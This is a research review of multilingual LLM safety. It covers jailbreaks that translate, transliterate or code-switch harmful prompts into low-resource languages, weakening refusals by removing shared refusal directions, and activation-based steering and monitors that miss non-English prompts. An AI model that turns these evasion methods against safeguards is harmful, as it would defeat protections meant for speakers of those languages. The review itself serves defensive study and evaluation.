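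Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and elsewhere found a smaller gap in two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues report that the share of acceptable answers in every language compared was within about 10% to 15% of the English results. An answer was acceptable if it was both safe and relevant, and some of the prompts were harmless. In some categories of harm, the two models' Swahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so the model mattered more than the language there.

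Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results pooled across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, and to 99.53% on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. It refused at most 0.34% of benign requests, so it didn't achieve these rates by refusing everything.

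These averages could hide a weakness in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate of harmful answers in any one language could be at most about 3% given the claude.ai figure, but up to 37% given the other. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. None of the seven is low-resource by web share.

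### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

All these rates depend on how a study classifies answers, and answers are harder to classify in languages that the model writes badly. In a Telugu example from Vij and colleagues, a model was asked whether a named man was someone's biological parent. It wrote incomprehensible Telugu, then switched to English to explain where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. It neither refused nor revealed anything about the man. The institutes introduced a "not applicable" label for such cases, and Marx and Dunaiski also counted unrelated and nonsensical answers separately. In their single-prompt test, language clearly affected which kinds of answer the models gave, but its effect on harmful answers alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

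*Minionese* counts an attack as successful if its automatic judge doesn't classify the answer as a refusal. It first discards answers that are very short, badly encoded or in an unexpected language, but fluent English on an unrelated topic would pass this filter. The success rates in the lowest-resource languages are therefore upper limits on how often the answers were harmful.

AI judges also make the opposite mistake and accept harmful answers. In the institutes' test, they disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, most often because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The annotators also found that models avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and that in Cantonese they sometimes steer the user towards a legal alternative without saying no. A judge that looks for stock refusal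 phrases could record these indirect refusals as compliance, and a refusal score based on the first word could miss them too.

### Four ways to change a prompt

*Minionese* separates the effect of the language from the effect of how the text is altered. It takes 385 harmful English prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, and produces four versions of each prompt in 18 languages. The first is a plain translation. The second, "translationese", goes through an extra round of machine translation. The third, transliteration, writes the translation in another script. The fourth, code-switching, leaves most of the prompt in English but translates the words that make it harmful.

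When harmful prompts were simply translated, the models generally answered more of them in lower-resource tiers. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% in the top tier, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Averages for the lowest tier were about 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 35% for Aya Expanse 8B. Swahili had higher rates than its tier would suggest, at 96% for Qwen and 95% for Aya. The extra round of translation raised the rates further in some languages, for example from 14% to 51% in Korean for Aya.

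The success rate of code-switching varied less across tiers. On Llama it was 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu, and on Aya it was 62% for both. The study suggests that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language. A simpler explanation is that the model can't interpret the few words that make the request harmful. The prompt would then amount to an innocuous English request with a few words missing, and the answer might be harmless even though the study counts it as a success.

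The transliteration results are harder to trust. Prompts in romanised Korean succeeded 98% to 99% of the time on Aya and Llama, and those figures may well be real. But the study also reports a 0% success rate for transliterated Scottish Gaelic on Qwen, compared with 90% for plain translation. Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should have left the prompts almost unchanged. The 0% seems more likely to be a data error than a real improvement in safety.

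Another inconsistency affects the claim that safety drops sharply between the second and third tiers. The study classifies each combination of language and change by whether the model mostly refuses or mostly answers. It puts Aya at 95% "comply" in the lowest tier, which would be 19 of 20 combinations. But it also reports that Aya answered no transliterated prompts in Gaelic or Yoruba, so at most 18 could qualify. The drop appears in all three models, where the share of combinations that the model mostly refuses falls from 75–88% in the second tier to 31–50% in the third.

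### What each explanation predicts

The internal findings offer four possible reasons why a model answers a translated harmful prompt, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Weak separation | The model answers harmful prompts and refuses harmless ones, and even a probe trained in that language does badly |
| Lower scores | The model refuses less of everything, but harmful prompts still score above harmless ones along the English direction |
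| Broken link to refusal | The model refuses less often than in English at the same harm score |
| Turned direction | The English direction separates the prompts poorly, but a probe trained in that language works |

*Minionese* provides measurements to check these against. For each model, it fitted five perpendicular refusal directions, starting from the English one, and measured the gap between the averages for harmful and harmless prompts along each. Along the first direction, the gap was 9.7 units in English and 5.3 in other languages for Qwen, 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. Along the other four, the gaps outside English were near or below zero. In Aya, for example, harmful prompts in Japanese and Korean scored lower than harmless ones along the second direction. The fitting rewarded directions that worked in other languages, so the failure of the other four is good evidence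 that models share only one refusal direction across languages. For the same reason, the first direction may transfer somewhat better than a purely English one would.

The gap along that shared direction is therefore only 27% to 62% as large outside English, which fits weak separation. Scores may also be lower overall, as Aziz and colleagues found. Refusals of harmless prompts would help to distinguish weak separation from lower overall scores, but the study reports refusals only for the harmful prompts, although it also generated answers to their harmless twins.

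The Swahili results look more like the effect of a turned direction. Probes trained on Swahili separated the twins well, but the gap between the twins along the shared refusal direction was close to zero in all three models. This agrees with most of the near-perpendicular Swahili vectors that Oppong and colleagues found. Aziz and colleagues' pooled direction separated harmful Swahili prompts from ordinary instructions, but that is an easier test than separating matched twins.

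In the lowest tier, the gap along the shared direction was near zero for every language, and the study concludes that the harm signal has collapsed. Probes in Yoruba and Zulu performed near chance, which supports this conclusion. Guaraní had silhouette scores at or below zero throughout. In Javanese and Scottish Gaelic, the signal could still exist along a different direction. The smallest angle between the English probe directions and those of the lowest tier was 85 to 90 degrees, compared with 40 to 65 degrees for the top tier. The study reports no baseline for these angles, so it is unclear how much of the difference is noise.

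The evidence for a broken link comes mainly from Sarvam-30B and from the prompts that Aziz and colleagues flagged and steered without getting a refusal. *Minionese* found no such cases and classified most failures as mixed, with both signals weak. But it set the refusal threshold at 0.95 without showing that the models start to refuse at that point, so its classification is only a rough guide.

A weaker harm signal along the shared direction is the best general explanation for why plain translation works as a jailbreak. The internal findings explain the other changes less well. *Minionese* says that romanised text destroys the harm signal before it can trigger refusal, but its probes, silhouette scores and angles all come from plain translations. None of the four explanations accounts for the long English conversations, since refusal works best in English.

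### One refusal direction for many languages

If refusals in German and English depend on the same direction, safety training in English can protect German speakers without any German examples. However, Lemofouet and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly helped in languages well represented in the model's original training text. They also cite Bansal and Mishra, who found that safety training on a carefully chosen subset of languages can generalise to many others. A developer may therefore not need examples in every language, but English alone is probably not enough.

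The same sharing across languages makes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, easier to compromise. Someone who weakens the shared direction weakens refusals in many languages at once, such as Thai and Polish, even if they don't speak them. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, and modified models of this kind are already public, including the two that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested.

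Further training can have a similar effect. *Minionese* cites Poppi and colleagues, who found that compromising a model through training in one language made it less safe in others, and that only about 20% of the parameters were involved. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan also weakened models' safety by training them on entirely harmless text in a new language. A team that adapts an open model to Hausa could therefore make it less safe without meaning to, and would need to test its refusals again afterwards.

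Speakers of low-resource languages are at a disadvantage. In Ivanova's results, the damage from removing the English direction transferred to Bashkir better than the protection from adding it.

### Harm that translated prompts leave out

Most of the harmful prompts in these studies began as English requests, so they test whether a model refuses what English-speaking researchers thought to ask. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise a different kind of failure, which Inuwa-Dutse found when testing OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in Hausa. The model recommended toxic local products and presented them as safe for people. Asking whether a product is safe is not a harmful request, so a refusal or harmfulness direction read from the prompt is unlikely to help. The danger comes from the false answer, which a truth probe might catch, but only if the model encodes the fact that the product is toxic.

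Translation can also change whether a request is harmful. Canadian annotators judged the answers to the institutes' Cantonese prompts in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some of the prompts no longer tested malicious use in that context. LoDNA shows that more natural local wording barely changes the measured directions, but its questions still come from English. The IndoSafety prompts are a partial exception because native speakers wrote or edited them.

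For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from local rules instead. They used language models to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in their original languages and to write test cases from those rules, without any translation. Human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the labels they checked. The benchmark is for guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers. Its languages include Japanese and Turkish but no African languages. It adds missing local context, but mostly for languages that already have plenty of text.

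### From open models to larger closed ones

Researchers need access to a model's activations to measure or change a direction, so nearly all the internal evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 30 billion parameters. For closed models, researchers have only refusal rates and capability scores.

Larger models seem to handle other languages better internally. In Ahmad and colleagues' study of factual claims, the loss between activations and answers nearly disappeared in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 99.2% of its English capability score in both Bengali and Swahili, so if it answers harmful requests in those languages, poor understanding is unlikely to be the reason. But Llama-3.1-70B's results in Telugu suggest that a model can understand a harmful request and still not refuse it.

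Large closed models probably share representations across languages, since open models from several developers do. They may also share a single refusal direction across languages, but that is a guess. Similar refusal rates in English and Swahili could come from a shared direction, from safety training in Swahili, or from a separate filter that blocks the request. Anthropic ran the tests in its system card without its additional production safeguards, so a filter is unlikely to explain those results, but the tests don't include Swahili or any other low-resource language.

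## Using English directions to restore refusals in other languages

Harmful prompts in low-resource languages tend to score lower along the harmfulness direction. One fix is to add the direction back while the model runs, but adding it to every prompt also raises the scores of harmless requests. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) used an English direction to raise Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests in Igala, a language of north-central Nigeria, by 81 percentage points. The steered model also refused every harmless Igala request in the test.

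A useful repair has to make a model refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. Selectivity measures this as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. In English, Gemma-2-9B refuses 97.9% of harmful prompts and 2.0% of harmless ones, so its selectivity is about 96 percentage points.

### A classifier that decides when to steer

Aziz and colleagues use a classifier they call a few-shot latent gate to judge each prompt before they steer. They first compute a harmful-minus-harmless direction, scaled to length 1, for each of ten high-resource languages. They then stack these directions as the rows of a matrix and use the singular value decomposition to replace them with ten perpendicular directions that span the same space.

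If the columns of B are these ten directions, an activation h with thousands of entries reduces to ten numbers:

z = Bᵀh

After rescaling these numbers, logistic regression combines them into a single score:

g = w·z + c

The training data are 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each high-resource language, plus up to 32 of each kind in the target language. If g is above a threshold τ, the gate classifies the prompt as harmful and adds the pooled high-resource direction to the activation. If g is below τ, the gate removes that direction, which should prevent some false refusals.

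According to the main text, Aziz and colleagues picked the threshold τ that worked best on the target-language examples alone, but their written-out algorithm uses the whole training set, in which 64 target-language prompts would make up less than 2%. Those few prompts had a large effect on Llama, so the main text is probably right.

Most of the classifier's performance comes from a single direction. Its F1 score, averaged over the three models and several target-language sample sizes, was 0.776 with one direction and 0.810 with ten.

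The threshold matters for language B in the two-dimensional example, because with the English threshold the gate would flag no harmful prompts except those the toy model already refuses. With a threshold of 0.25 and a strong push, the selectivity is 79, the same as when 1.75 units are added to every prompt in B. So with only one direction, a gate does no better than adding a fixed amount chosen for that language. Real models have other directions that a gate could use, but Aziz and colleagues don't report the selectivity of plain addition with a separate amount for each language, so it is unclear how much the gate contributes.

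### Results in six low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues tested the gate in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They compared it with two earlier steering methods, which they adapted to the same training data. CAST, by Lee and colleagues, adds a refusal vector when the cosine between the activation and a second "condition" vector crosses a threshold. AdaSteer, by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues, steers along a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction, and calculates the strength of each from the prompt's last token. The table shows mean selectivity over the six languages.

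| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Gate, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Gate with 32 target-language examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, same data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, same data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

CAST scored 33.6, slightly below the unsteered models' 34.0, so the gate improves on the unsteered models by about 20 points. AdaSteer refused 53% of harmless prompts. However, it averaged 29.4 with the vectors its developers released, so its 6.8 partly reflects how poorly it adapted to the new data.

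With the target-language examples, the gate raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. In Swahili, Gemma reached a selectivity of 93, close to its English score. Qwen's selectivity was about 39 in Yoruba and 40 in Burmese, but its errors differed. In Yoruba it refused 87% of harmful prompts but also 49% of harmless ones. In Burmese it refused only 11% of harmless prompts but answered about half of the harmful ones.

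All of these figures use ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts, so selectivity would probably be lower on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The figures also depend on which model judges the replies. When Aziz and colleagues had another model, Qwen3Guard, label replies in four of the six languages, Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 12 points higher on average, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts barely changed.

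They also checked whether steering damaged the models' general ability, using a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test in four of the languages. Accuracy changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point. But the unsteered models scored only 23% to 35%, and guessing gives 25%, so the test had little room to show a decline.

The gate also worked on IndoSafety's harmful prompts. Refusals rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, 15% to 89% in Gemma and 16% to 60% in Llama. The gate was less effective on topics specific to the region, such as separatism and religious tensions. Qwen still failed to refuse 39% of those prompts after the classifier had flagged them and the gate had added the direction, compared with 28% of the full set. For Llama, the figures were 50% and 38%. The test had no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary Indonesian questions the gate would block.

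### Why Llama got worse without local examples

With only high-resource data, the gate lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. Llama refused fewer harmful prompts in all six languages, and in Khmer the refusal rate fell from 45% to 25%. The removal step probably caused this. If a harmful Khmer prompt scores below a threshold set on high-resource languages, the gate treats it as harmless and removes the part of the activation that might have led Llama to refuse. Llama is then less likely to refuse the prompt than it would be without the gate.

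Removal can help when the classifier is right. In Yoruba, the gate with only high-resource data cut Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts from 30% to 20%. A developer could drop the removal step for languages where the classifier often misses harmful prompts, but Aziz and colleagues don't report testing this.

One or two target-language examples of each kind were often enough to make the classifier more accurate. Examples from another low-resource language can sometimes replace them. In Gemma, the classifier's F1 score was 0.912 with examples from the target language and 0.908 with examples from a different one. The scores were 0.843 and 0.792 in Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 in Llama. Examples from a different language worked worst in Llama, which is also the model that most needs target-language examples.

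Better thresholds would mainly help Gemma, where the classifier's misses cause nearly all the remaining failures. They would do less for Llama and least for Qwen, which often fails to refuse even after the gate has flagged and steered a prompt.

### Latent Space Refusal Anchoring

Faruna's method needs no target-language data. He computed a difference in means from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, then used it to set a minimum score for every prompt:

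h′ = h + max(0, α − hᵀv̂)v̂

Here v̂ is the English direction scaled to length 1. The formula raises an activation's score to α if it is below α, and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged.

This design is weak because it removes the difference between harmless and harmful prompts along the English direction. If α is 2.5, a harmless prompt that scores 0 and a harmful one that scores 1.5 both end up at 2.5, so the harmless prompt is moved further. If the model still refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, that must be because of other parts of the activation.

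Faruna tested Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, along with Swahili and Arabic, using 100 harmful prompts per language (90 in Igala) and 50 harmless ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, α = 70:

| Language | Harmful refused before | Harmful refused after | Harmless refused after | Selectivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% | 45 |
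| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% | 12 |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% | 1 |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% | 1 |

The method worked fairly well in Igbo and Igala, but in Hausa the model refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. According to the paper's abstract, the method makes Mistral and Qwen refuse under 8% of harmless prompts, which doesn't match the Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili or Igbo figures at this strength. Mistral-7B's refusals of harmful prompts rose by 75 points in Igala, where it refused 6% of harmless prompts, and by 25 points in Yoruba, where it refused 8%.

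In Llama-3.1-70B, the refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in the four main languages. Faruna did not measure how often this model refused harmless prompts, so the model might have been refusing everything, as Llama-3-8B nearly did.

For Llama-3-8B, he also tried a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering with one of these features raised refusals of harmful prompts by 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala and 53 in Hausa, but only 6 in Yoruba. He again did not count refusals of harmless prompts. He reports that the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts changed by 2.35 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence in Igbo and 1.35 in Igala. Both are above 1 nat, the level below which he argues the model can't be refusing everything.

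Many of the refusals in the smaller models may not be about harm. Faruna read 128 replies and found that most of the replies flagged as refusals in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters expressed uncertainty about the language. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the flagged Yoruba replies and 84% of the flagged Igala replies were genuine refusals.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Llama-3-8B is listed as refusing 46% of harmful Swahili prompts before steering, so the reported rise of 62 points would put it above 100% unless the two numbers come from different runs. The rises in Igbo, Hausa and Arabic have the same problem. The paper says MMLU scores fell by less than 0.35 points at every effective strength, but Mistral lost 0.98 points at a strength of 2, far below the 25 it needed for its best results. The method may be useful in a few combinations of model and language,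 but these results don't establish that it restores safety in African languages generally.

### The claim about Arabic

In a funding application on Manifund, a grant platform, Faruna says that English refusal directions made models less safe in Arabic on every architecture he tested. His refusal-anchoring paper, which the application cites as the source, doesn't support this claim. It reports that Arabic refusals fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-70B, 10 points in Qwen2.5-7B and up to 83 points in Llama-3-8B with the sparse-autoencoder feature. But with the ordinary English direction, they rose by 21 points in Llama-3-8B, which also refused 96% of harmless prompts. The paper gives no Arabic figure for Mistral, the fourth model.

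Other experiments, however, suggest that English directions can strengthen refusals in Arabic. Wang and colleagues raised compliance in Arabic, among other languages, by removing the English direction. Arabic refusals in their models therefore depend on that direction, and adding it should strengthen them. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) tested a permanent change to a model's weights based on a safety vector. A vector from English prompts substantially raised refusals of harmful Arabic prompts in every model tested, and a vector from Arabic prompts did the same for harmful English prompts.

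The refusal rates without steering also differed widely. Faruna found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts, while Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 82.5%. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests a problem with how one of the studies generated or labelled replies. Faruna used an unusually strong penalty on repeated words, which can garble text, and his paper doesn't describe how he flagged refusals automatically.

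Faruna attributes the failure to Arabic being too far from English in activation space. He measures this distance as 1 minus the cosine between the average activations on harmful prompts in the two languages. But in Llama-3-8B, Yoruba is farther from English (0.95) than Arabic is (0.90), and he counts Yoruba among the languages where his method works. The measure also doesn't subtract the harmless average, so it mixes differences between the languages with differences in how the model represents harm. The claim that English directions are generally harmful in Arabic is therefore unconfirmed, and the evidence on balance is against it.

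### Retraining the model

Steering has to run on every prompt, whereas retraining changes the model itself. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model when translations of the same prompt produce activations that point in the same direction. Developers can add this term to safety training designed for one language. They need prompts in several languages, but not a large set of carefully written answers in each.

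A monitor with a fixed threshold can miss a prompt in another language even when its activation points in the same direction as the English one. For example, the activation for a Swahili prompt might be parallel to its English counterpart but half as long. The cosine between them would be 1, but the Swahili score along any direction would be half the English score and could fall below the threshold. A developer who retrains a model this way would need to check the scores as well as the angles.

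*Who Bridges Safety?* retrains only the parts of a model that support safety in several languages. Adding training text in lower-resource languages made the safety behaviour transfer more reliably. The retrained model refused harmless prompts about as often as the original model did, including the prompts in *XSTest* that are written to look harmful.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) scaled up the activations of individual neurons associated with safety in English, which lowered the rate of harmful answers in several languages. This supports the idea that languages share safety mechanisms, but the lower rate alone doesn't show that the effect was limited to harmful requests.

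### Blocking prompts instead of steering

A classifier can also protect users without changing the model's activations. OMNIGuard, by Sahil Verma and colleagues, averages the activations over all of a prompt's tokens at one layer and gives the result to a harmfulness classifier. It chooses the layer using a score based on pairs of translated sentences. Aziz and colleagues trained OMNIGuard on their ten high-resource languages and fine-tuned it on the same target-language examples they used for their gate. Their own smaller classifier did about as well as OMNIGuard or better, especially in Qwen.

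A system could simply show a fixed refusal whenever such a classifier flags a prompt. In the six low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues' classifier flagged 85% of harmful prompts in Qwen and 68% in Llama, while the steered models refused only 63% and 48%. Blocking would have stopped many more harmful requests in both models. In Gemma, both figures were about 91%. But blocking would also stop every harmless prompt that the classifier flagged, including some that a steered model would still answer. Aziz and colleagues don't report how many there were.

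The approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Data needed | Access needed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot gate | Labelled prompts in ten high-resource languages, ideally with 32 of each kind in the target language | Read and change activations | Can weaken refusals when the classifier misses a harmful prompt |
| Refusal anchoring | Labelled English prompts | Read and change activations | Can make the model refuse nearly all harmless prompts |
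| OMNIGuard | Labelled prompts in several languages | Read activations | Blocks harmless prompts that it misjudges |
| Consistency training | Prompts in several languages and existing safety training data | Change weights | Can alter unrelated behaviour |

Anyone can apply these methods to an open model, but only the developer can apply them to a closed model that others use through an API.

### What to measure before relying on an English-derived monitor

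A company that wants to use an English-derived monitor in Swahili should first measure how many harmful and harmless Swahili prompts the monitor flags at the threshold the company plans to use. Neither AUROC nor the cosine with a Swahili direction can replace this test. The harmless prompts should include some that closely resemble harmful ones, and native speakers should write or check all the prompts.

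Estimating a monitor's catch rate takes more examples than setting its threshold. If the monitor catches 29 of 32 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 76% to 97%. If it catches 270 of 300, the interval is roughly 86% to 93%. The test prompts also have to be different from those used to choose the threshold.

The company should then look separately at the harmful prompts that the model answers, because a monitor adds little by catching prompts that the model would refuse anyway. In language B, a monitor with the English threshold catches none of the harmful prompts that the toy model answers. With the threshold lowered to 0.25, it would catch 85% of them. Something similar may happen in real models, since harmful prompts that score low are harder to detect and less likely to trigger a refusal.

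Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem if few prompts are harmful. Suppose one Swahili prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of harmless ones. It would flag 111 harmless prompts for every harmful one it caught. That might be acceptable if a flag triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the request. If the false alarm rate is higher in Yoruba than in English, a monitor that blocks flagged requests will block a larger share of Yoruba speakers' harmless requests.

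The overall failure rate of a monitor or model doesn't show why it fails. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that the usual jailbreak success rate combines several influences on safety in a single number. To separate the causes, a company could label some of the failures by hand as mistranslations, misunderstandings or real compliance with a harmful request. These need different remedies, since a new threshold, for example, wouldn't fix a bad translation.

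If the company also steers the model, it should test the exact strength it will use in each language. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He designed the vector to do this, so refusal directions may not behave the same way, but the result shows that increasing the strength can change the effect rather than just amplify it. Low-resource languages often need stronger steering, so testing at the strength used for English isn't enough.

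The company should repeat these tests if it later steers the model for another purpose. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards or away from traits such as self-awareness and power-seeking. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average success rate of English jailbreaks from 1.5% to 12.5%, although the steering vectors weren't meant to affect refusal. Removing the standard refusal direction from those vectors only reduced the rate to 10.8%, so checking their overlap with that direction can't replace testing the steered model.
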